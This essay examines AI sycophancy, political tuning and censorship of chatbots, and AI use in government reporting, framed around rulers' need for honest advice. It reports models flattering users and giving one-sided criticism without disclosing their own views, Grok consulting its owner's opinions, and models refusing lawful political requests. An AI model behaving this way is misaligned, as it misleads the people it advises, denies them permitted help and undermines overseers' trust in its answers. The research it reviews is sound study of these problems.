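Some of the ratings come from people who compare two answers to the same question and tend to prefer the one that matches what they already believe. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found this preference in comparison data from the AI company Anthropic. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer a person would choose. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), the reward model then treats agreement with the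 user as part of what makes an answer good.

A slight preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose they choose the agreeable answer over a franker one 55% of the time, or odds of 1.22 to 1. A standard form of this training multiplies the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by that ratio raised to some power, which is larger when developers push harder for reward. With a power of 10, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards.

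*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) amplifies sycophancy is observational. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tests this more directly, using models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, a user's stated preference raised agreement by 19 percentage points before the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and by 42 points after it.

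### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As Goodhart's law would predict, the thumbs-up count stopped being a useful sign of a good answer once training made it a target.

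Before the release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This was a reception failure inside OpenAI, since the testers' warning reached the people who decided on the launch, but they gave more weight to the test results and the users' approval.

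### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. It reports that the models did so "49% more often than humans", but the difference was 49 percentage points.

On general requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. In a draft of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report rates for the models of 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. That average is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. An increase of 49% over the human rate, rather than 49 percentage points, would have brought the models only to 58%.

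The other comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* indicates that the figure of 49 covers both sets of questions. In a third set, which described harmful actions such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

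The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts. Another group of people would probably have excused some of the writers, although the researchers report similar results with paid online workers as judges. For the general requests, the researchers left out the roughly 70% of answers that took no clear side. Across all answers in the draft's data, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user 19% of the time, and people did so 12% of the time. The gap was larger for open disapproval, which appeared in 19% of people's answers and 2% of GPT-4o's.

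The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or told them they were wrong. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. These effects were larger in the two experiments with invented quarrels. In the live chats, participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Telling people that advice came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

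It is unclear how much of this difference the agreeable chatbot caused, because the study had no comparison group that thought about the quarrel without a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's conduct as unjustified, so it may have reduced people's certainty as much as the agreeable one increased it.

### Why confirming evidence misleads

A model can mislead people without praising them, by choosing examples that fit what they already think. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another example.

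| Examples the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the model | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary model. Another group used a chatbot told to praise them, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so praise does not seem to have been the main problem. People also did better with random examples than with contradictory ones, though the experiment was not designed to compare those two. Unlike random examples, contradictory ones are still chosen based on the person's guess.

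Suppose someone thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers that rise by two" and "any even numbers". The first rule always produces examples like 8-10-12, and the second does so, say, one time in ten. Seeing 8-10-12 should raise the person's belief in the first rule from 50% to 91%, and a second such example should raise it to 99%. But if the person guesses the first rule and a chatbot picks examples to fit that guess, it will show 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so the belief should stay at 50%. The person's reasoning is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the examples were chosen independently of the guess. The confessions that governors sent the Qianlong emperor in 1768 had the same flaw as evidence, because he had already told the governors what plot to look for.

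### Sycophantic advice that still helped

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite of what most experts feared. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

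The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. But its advice, on average, moved people away from their leanings. Among people who decided alone, those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the choices vary). The chatbot's advice narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, though in most of them the change was too small to rule out chance. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became somewhat more accurate. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

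Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. This raised the share of supporting points to 77%, and the gap was then about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore made the advice less useful, but even heavy sycophancy did not drive people further apart. Participants also found this chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng's participants preferred the agreeable chatbot, but the alternative they were given condemned them. People may like some agreement without always wanting more.

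One explanation is that users expect the bias and adjust for it. If an adviser usually offers six arguments for a client's view and four against, a client who hears five of each has reason to be less confident in that view. In line with this, people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their leanings than those who used it less.

Differences between the experiments can explain why this result seems to conflict with Batista and Griffiths's. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence participants had. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants had a full description of the decision, and the chatbot could add facts and arguments they had overlooked. Most of the decisions were also new to them, so they had little reason to be attached to their first leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to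 people's identities.

### Why seeing through the bias is not enough

That experiment shows that sycophantic advice can be better than none, but not how it compares with honest advice, because no one in it talked to an unbiased chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) makes that comparison in a theoretical model. The AI in the model has more information than the person it advises, and its objective is both to be accurate and to make that person feel well off. It therefore slants its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

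Naive users mistake a flattering AI's tilt toward their views for information, and their political preferences start to distort their beliefs about facts. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for the predictable part of it. But they still learn less than they would from an honest AI, because the flattering AI's answers also depend less on the facts.

Suppose the risk that a war goes badly is equally likely to be 20%, 50% or 80%. An honest AI reports these risks as low, medium and high. A flattering AI reports both 20% and 50% as "low". A president who knows this can correctly take "low" to mean 35% on average, but cannot tell whether the risk is 20% or 50%.

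Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. The distortion matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict, as when a leader hopes a war will be easy but suspects that it won't be. Such a leader has the most need for an accurate answer. Greater sophistication among users helps them interpret the AI's messages, but it can also make those messages worse.

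### What reduces sycophancy, and how current models score

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed its training techniques and the model's standing instructions, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Other researchers have reduced sycophancy by training models on artificial examples. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training method that stops agreement from rising and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no number of comparisons between answers can fully separate a better answer from a more agreeable one.

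These efforts have not solved the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Parikh tested 106 models on everyday choices and found more mixed results. When a user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" about a cat's name, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often than when the question was neutral, while the recent GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

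Developers may have trained recent models to resist one familiar wording that invites agreement, though Parikh's data cannot confirm this. If they did, a sycophancy test that relied on that wording would make the models look less sycophantic than they are. The study is also limited because the choices had no right answer and the models could reply only yes or no, so a "no" may have been a refusal to judge.

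### What carries over to a ruler

All of these experiments studied ordinary users, with only a quarrel, a puzzle or a few dollars at stake, so any conclusion about rulers is an inference.

An AI adviser has no post, estate or life to lose, so it lacks the fear that kept many officials silent under Stalin and Mao. But AI models learn to agree even without that fear, much as the subordinates in Prendergast's "A Theory of Yes Men" do.

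A ruler can also reveal his opinion in the question. Stalin might have typed that he had concluded Hitler would not attack before defeating Britain, and then asked whether the latest report from Berlin was disinformation. Nearly all of Parikh's models gave way to a similarly plain statement, although it was about a cat's name, which has no right answer, unlike a question about an invasion. The subject may matter too. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites evidence that models adopt a self-described expert's mistake more often in international law than in elementary mathematics, and a ruler's questions are usually more like the law. Leaving the opinion out of the question, as Han Fei advised, helps less when the ruler has published it, as Putin did in his 2021 essay on Ukraine, which a model could read as easily as an FSB officer could.

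A ruler can replace a model that displeases him far more easily than he can replace a minister. If he keeps whichever model he likes best, he makes the same mistake OpenAI made when it used thumbs-up ratings to train its model. He would not necessarily choose a flatterer, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. But their preference may not carry over to a ruler who has spent years among people who agree with him.

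The way a ruler checks advice can make an AI adviser more likely to agree with him. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as its advertising promises. More reliable AIs give bolder answers, so if users check every answer equally often, the company does best to make its AI exaggerate. If they check surprising answers much more often, it does best to shade some answers towards what users already believe, because users check those answers less. Suppose a ruler's staff examine 80% of the forecasts that contradict him and 10% of those that agree with him. They are then eight times as likely to examine a mistaken forecast if it contradicts him. Checking both kinds equally would remove the company's reason to flatter, though in this model it would still have a reason to exaggerate.

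An aide can test whether an AI adviser is swayed by the ruler's wishes by asking it the same question in two fresh conversations, once as if the ruler favoured an attack and once as if he opposed it. If the estimated chance of success is 70% in the first and 45% in the second, the ruler's wishes have affected at least one of the answers. A minister would remember the first conversation, so Taizong could not have tested Wei Zheng this way. Egorov and Sonin suggest a more careful version, which varies the user's stated wishes and beliefs separately to measure how closely the advice follows the facts. But matching answers can still be wrong if the model relies on false reports.

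## AI systems tuned by a state, an owner or a developer

Sycophantic models give different people different answers, depending on what each seems to want. A state, an owner or a developer can also shape a model's answers through training, filters or instructions. This central tuning can give everyone the same slanted answer. Every commercial chatbot has some, if only to stop it from helping people build weapons. Central tuning harms a ruler when it distorts answers he needs, such as whether a policy is failing.

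### Where tuning enters a model

A government that controls the press influences the text that models learn from, including models built abroad. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained an American model, Llama 2 13B, further on such material. After 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

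Developers can add their own slant in post-training, when raters or rules mark some answers as better than others. They also write standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see. Separate software can block or delete an answer the model has already written. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan describes using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to a section of the Great Wall. When the conversation touched on Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared, including what she wanted to know about tickets and opening times.

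If censors removed every account of a protest before training, nobody can recover the information from the model, but if an instruction or a filter suppresses it, the model still contains it, much as the correct harvest figure may still be in a village ledger. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) cites a study that found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's written reasoning that its final answers reworded or left out.

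The person who asks usually sees only the answer. They can notice when a chat is deleted, but not when a fluent paragraph leaves out a fact.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, companies submit a test of 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within official limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

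In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models scored for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

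Censored training data can't explain all of this. If it did, the Chinese models would have answered much more freely in English, but language made less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable. ChatGLM, the only one of the four released before the rules took effect, refused least. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it.

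In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They changed only the city names and the word for the government between versions of each request. Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign country. American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign country.

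The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. China's censors have traditionally tolerated much of this criticism because rulers learn from it about corruption and failed policies. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the models' broader refusals leave the government with less information. The size of this loss is unclear because people can still write complaints without AI.

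These experiments mostly concern what citizens can find out or do, but the CEIAS test is closer to what a leader might ask. It covered 40 topics in 36 countries and Taiwan, including each government's position on international disputes. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, the Chinese model Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then set out China's policy. A Chinese diplomat who relied on that answer would learn mainly what his own ministry already says. On the ten worst topics, Chinese official positions replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin.

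These rates are rough because CEIAS asked each question once, used an AI model to score the answers and accessed the models through an outside service that may have added its own instructions. Another Chinese model, Qwen, failed only about 14% of the time in either language, so the rules do not seem to make such recitation unavoidable.

### The "spirals of delusion" argument

Before chatbots became popular, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, predicted that AI would mislead autocrats. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had argued that AI might turn a dictatorship's central control of information from a weakness into its main advantage.

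They argue that a model trained on an authoritarian state's data will repeat the official picture, because officials falsify figures that affect their careers and citizens hide their opinions. A government that acts on the model's output will then produce more data of the same kind. Democracies have similar problems, but critics there can point out the errors. In an autocracy the errors grow because the ruler has silenced many of the people who would point them out.

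Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, later called these "plausibility claims" and pointed to an experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang as better evidence. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive posts. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censorship the more censorship and repression there had already been. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they had been hiding. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

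*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how censorship and propaganda affect AI developed in democracies, while data from democracies help authoritarian governments build AI for repression. That help has limits, since the coded language people use on Weibo may not resemble what they write on Twitter (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In late 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for.

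The claim about biased data has held up well, as the work by Waight and colleagues indicates. The claim that models will repeat official beliefs now needs qualifying, because language models learn from many countries' text, which includes other accounts alongside Chinese propaganda, and people may be able to undo some of the later tuning. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports on a company that trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers. The DeepSeek model had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, but the new model answered that evidence showed they existed. This was a single pair of models, however, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance.

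The original argument is strongest for questions that only domestic data can answer. Foreign text can give a model information about detention camps that journalists and researchers have investigated, but it can't show whether people in a quiet province are angry about a new tax.

Foreign researchers now publish detailed papers on the faults of Chinese models. A leader in Beijing could read them, though someone would probably have to point them out to him.

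### Keeping an uncensored model for the ruler

The obvious reply to Farrell and colleagues is that a ruler can censor the public's AI and keep an uncensored model for himself. The Chinese rules leave room for this because they do not cover systems that an organisation uses internally without offering them to the public. The Communist Party already has a similar arrangement for news. Journalists and researchers write secret bulletins called *neican* ("internal reference"), which SCMP's *How China’s leaders stay in touch with reality* describes as a way to give leaders "unvarnished truths".

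Secrecy does not protect the bulletins' writers from their readers, just as it did not protect those who wrote secret memorials to the Qing emperors. In interviews for Associated Press' *In Xi’s China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists said that the system was struggling to produce frank assessments as Xi Jinping consolidated his power, because questioning the party line had become risky even in confidence.

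Engineers who built a private model for a ruler would also have him as their audience. During post-training, somebody must decide whether "the policy is failing" is a better answer than "the policy faces some difficulties". Nobody may notice if the model is too polite, but if it calls the ruler's favourite policy a mistake, he may ask who trained it to say so. The engineers would therefore have a reason to make it cautious even if nobody ordered them to. An aide who read its answers to the ruler would have a reason to soften them further.

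One Chinese model made for internal use seems to have been censored. In May 2024, an institute under the internet regulator was testing a model whose core content included Xi Jinping Thought, the leader's official philosophy, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*. The institute praised the "professionalism and authority" of its source texts, according to The Decoder. Nothing suggests that Xi takes advice from this model, but it gives some idea of what officials consider safe to build.

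A ruler could avoid the engineers' caution by downloading a foreign model and running it on his own computers. This works well for questions that public sources cover, such as how foreign analysts rate his army. But he would have to trust a rival country's product, and Stalin dismissed British warnings because he distrusted Britain.

Foreign models can also be deferential. When Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise governments that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a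 protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a careful ruler could find a franker model.

### Grok and its owner

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how a private owner's opinions can enter a model. In February 2025 users discovered that it had a standing instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

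That July, when users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so in the model's instructions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that, since xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company then changed the instructions to rule this out.

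In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with their prompts. Some users had asked leading questions, so ordinary sycophancy may explain part of the episode.

The July case is the most worrying of the three for a government, because apparently nobody had ordered the model to look up its owner's views. Users noticed only because Grok displayed its searches, and they would have had no such evidence if training had built the same opinions into the model. That same month, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its competitors. A government that relies on one owner's model risks ending up like the Kangxi emperor, whose minister Mingzhu allegedly chose the censors who were supposed to report on him.

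### The American order on ideological bias

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The concern had a real basis, since in early 2024 Google's Gemini had drawn historical figures, including America's founders, with the wrong race or sex.

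The order sensibly requires that users be able to see a slant. But the only ideology it singles out is "diversity, equity and inclusion", which the administration opposes, and the administration's own agencies judge whether a supplier complies. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to guess what the president considers neutral.

The order is much milder than China's rules, because it leaves companies free to sell the public whatever they like and lets them show compliance by disclosing their instructions and test results. But it applies to the models that officials use, which the Chinese rules exempt if the public can't use them.

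### Tests of balance and covert steering

Developers test their own models for political balance and publish the results. Anthropic asks a model to help with opposing sides of the same issue and checks whether the help is equally good. The company reported a score of 94% for one of its Claude models in November 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Each company designed its own test and used AI models to score the answers.

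A model can argue either side well on request and still favour one of them when someone asks for advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 questions with no correct answer, from student debt to software design. They first made each model choose a side several times and treated its usual choice as its own position. In new conversations, they either asked it to argue for a given side or said they leaned towards one and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's usual choice.

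Suppose a reply scores +4 when the user leans towards the model's side and +2 when the user leans against it. The average, 3, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 1, measures the user's influence. A model that only flattered the user would score +4 and −4, which gives 0 for the influence of its own position and 4 for the user's.

All six models argued the side they were asked to argue almost perfectly, whichever side they had chosen themselves, but they behaved very differently when asked for help with a decision. The last two columns of the table cover all the subjects tested, not just public policy.

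| Model | Usual reply on public policy | Replies that criticised only the user's side | Share of those that disclosed the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No verdict | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | Favours the model's side | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Follows the user | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Follows the user | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | No verdict | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | Follows the user | 13% | 6% |

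Overall, the replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. The effect was weakest on public policy and more than four times as strong on moral questions.

Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. Ministral followed the user's political leaning almost perfectly, yet a simple statistical test of its internal activity could identify the side it had chosen with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for guessing. When the researchers altered that activity to oppose the model's own side, the replies of two of the three models reversed. A model can therefore still hold a position internally that its replies don't show.

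"Covert steering" may be too strong a term for some of this behaviour. A model that rates one side's case as stronger will naturally choose that side and criticise the other, and human advisers don't label every objection as opinion either. The study also used only one English wording for each kind of request and relied on AI judges. But even if nobody intended it, a reader who mistakes one-sided criticism for a neutral survey of the arguments is misled.

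A ruler might prefer a model with firm views to one that adopts his. Wei Zheng was useful to Taizong because he did not change his advice to suit the emperor. But Taizong knew whom Wei had served before and could ask him for his reasons, while the user of a chatbot can rarely find out which choices in training produced its opinion.

Agreement with the ruler and central tuning also require different checks. An aide can detect agreement by asking a question again with the ruler's stated wishes reversed and seeing whether the answer changes. A centrally tuned model can pass this test by giving the same slanted answer both times. To detect that slant, the aide has to change something else, such as the country in the question, the language or the company that made the model.

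When a ruler controls the tuning of the model that advises him, bias toward the user and bias toward the developer both favor his views. A model trained on his doctrine repeats it to him and to the ministers who might otherwise have warned him.

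## AI inside the government reporting chain

A ruler who doesn't use chatbots may still depend on them, because the officials who write and summarise his reports increasingly do. By late 2026 there was good public evidence of such use in several governments, but very little on whether it had made their reports more accurate.

### Announcements and documented use

*AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told a newspaper in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat "quite often" for a second opinion. One question he mentioned was whether the government should think the complete opposite, which is a sensible question for a model that tends to agree. His spokesperson said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. That protects secrets, but it also means he couldn't use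 the chatbots to find errors in his confidential reports.

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. An undated official page, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes the system as already sitting on the boards. But the cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor" only in September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess policies and recommend changes. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* includes no example of advice that changed a decision.

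The evidence of use is firmer in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools shaped the council's discussion of public programmes that September.

The federal advisers base their recommendations on "an approved set of inputs and sources". An approved list can keep out rumours and planted documents, but it also lets whoever approves it exclude a source that contradicts a ministry, which would build a selection failure into the system.

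American officials use AI on a much larger scale. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and later added ChatGPT and Grok. It is giving 3 million people access to the platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A senior official said in September that 1.7 million had used it and about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Another senior official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is larger than the first official's total, so the two were probably counting different things.

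The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person was involved in writing it. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also described plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence report, and would check drafts against the agency's professional standards.

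According to the Institute for Government, more than 1,000 officials in Britain had access to Redbox, a tool that could summarise the recommendations in papers sent to ministers. The government closed the central version in December 2025, but the Department for Business and Trade kept its own and lists checking the quality of ministerial papers among its uses (DBT, 2026).

The Chinese leadership discloses much less. Some local governments have advertised their use of AI. In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek for work such as checking official documents. It is unknown whether Xi Jinping reads briefings that AI helped to write.

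### How a warning travels when every rank uses AI

Suppose a rural clinic treats 14 people for an unfamiliar fever and three of them die. The laboratory has tested four samples, and two suggest a new virus. The district official responsible for local health services now has to write his quarterly report.

If he asks a model for a positive report and doesn't give it the clinic's notes, the model can't mention the fever. It will also turn a few careless notes into good prose. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) points out that institutions treat coherent, polished writing as a rough sign of effort, and that AI makes this sign useless. The paper is discussing letters from the public, but a ministry reading district reports has the same problem. But if the official must attach the clinic's records, software can compare them with his draft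 and flag the missing patients.

The ministry receives 200 such reports and uses a model to summarise them in two pages. The model can process all 200, which a busy civil servant may not do, and it might detect that a neighbouring district is running out of fever medicine. But a two-page summary has to omit nearly everything in the reports, and it could easily omit the 14 patients.

A British test gives some idea of how often AI overlooks things when sorting many documents. The government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations by theme. When the Scottish government first used it on a live consultation, experts also read every response, and the tool achieved an F1 score of 0.76, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. An F1 score combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the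 right labels that it found. If those shares were equal, the tool missed 24% of the labels it should have applied. The errors barely changed the ranking of the themes, which is reassuring for a consultation, where officials want to know what most people think. It is much less reassuring when officials need to find a warning that appears in only one report out of 200.

The summary may also overstate the danger, for example by turning "two of four samples suggest a new virus" into "a new virus is spreading". In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Three of the ten models went further than the original text in 26% to 73% of cases, even when told to be accurate. The models tested are now old, though the newer ones among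 them tended to do worse than their predecessors.

An aide then decides what to ask about the ministry's two pages. Asking "Are we meeting our health targets?" will probably get a yes, while asking "What here would most worry a doctor?" might bring up the fever, if the ministry's model kept it in. An aide who knows the leader has promised a national festival next month has a reason to ask the first question.

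The leader then reads that health services are meeting their targets. Unlike with a printed report, he can ask the model what it left out. But the model can't find the fever if it has only the ministry's summary. If it can search the 200 reports, it may find the fever, and if it can search the clinics' records, it may find the fever even though the district official left it out.

If three models in a row each keep a warning 90% of the time, the warning reaches the leader 73% of the time. A single model that reads the original report would deliver it 90% of the time. A model with the original can also check summaries for errors. Given only the misleading summary of the November 1967 estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam, a model would have repeated the summary's error, but one that compared the summary with the full text might have caught it.

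If all three ranks use the same model, the losses may compound less, because the second copy will probably keep a warning that the first copy kept. But the model may also drop the same kind of warning in every district. Human clerks leave out different things, so if the fever reached ten districts, somebody would probably mention it. If the model routinely drops small clusters of cases, all ten districts' reports could omit the fever, and the leader might take its absence as good news.

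### Cheaper lies and automatic checks

Large frauds, such as the Ryazan meat fraud, used to require accomplices, who might talk. With a language model, an official working alone could write a year of matching fake receipts, minutes and letters.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that plausible text is becoming far easier to produce than to check, which is a problem even when nobody is lying. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so the potential time saving is large. But staff presumably spent some of those 200 hours reading the source papers and noticing where they disagreed. Another official said his staff had used AI to write their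 best report in five years. He was praising his own team's work, and Rogelberg points out that it is not yet clear whether the department's AI-assisted work is any good.

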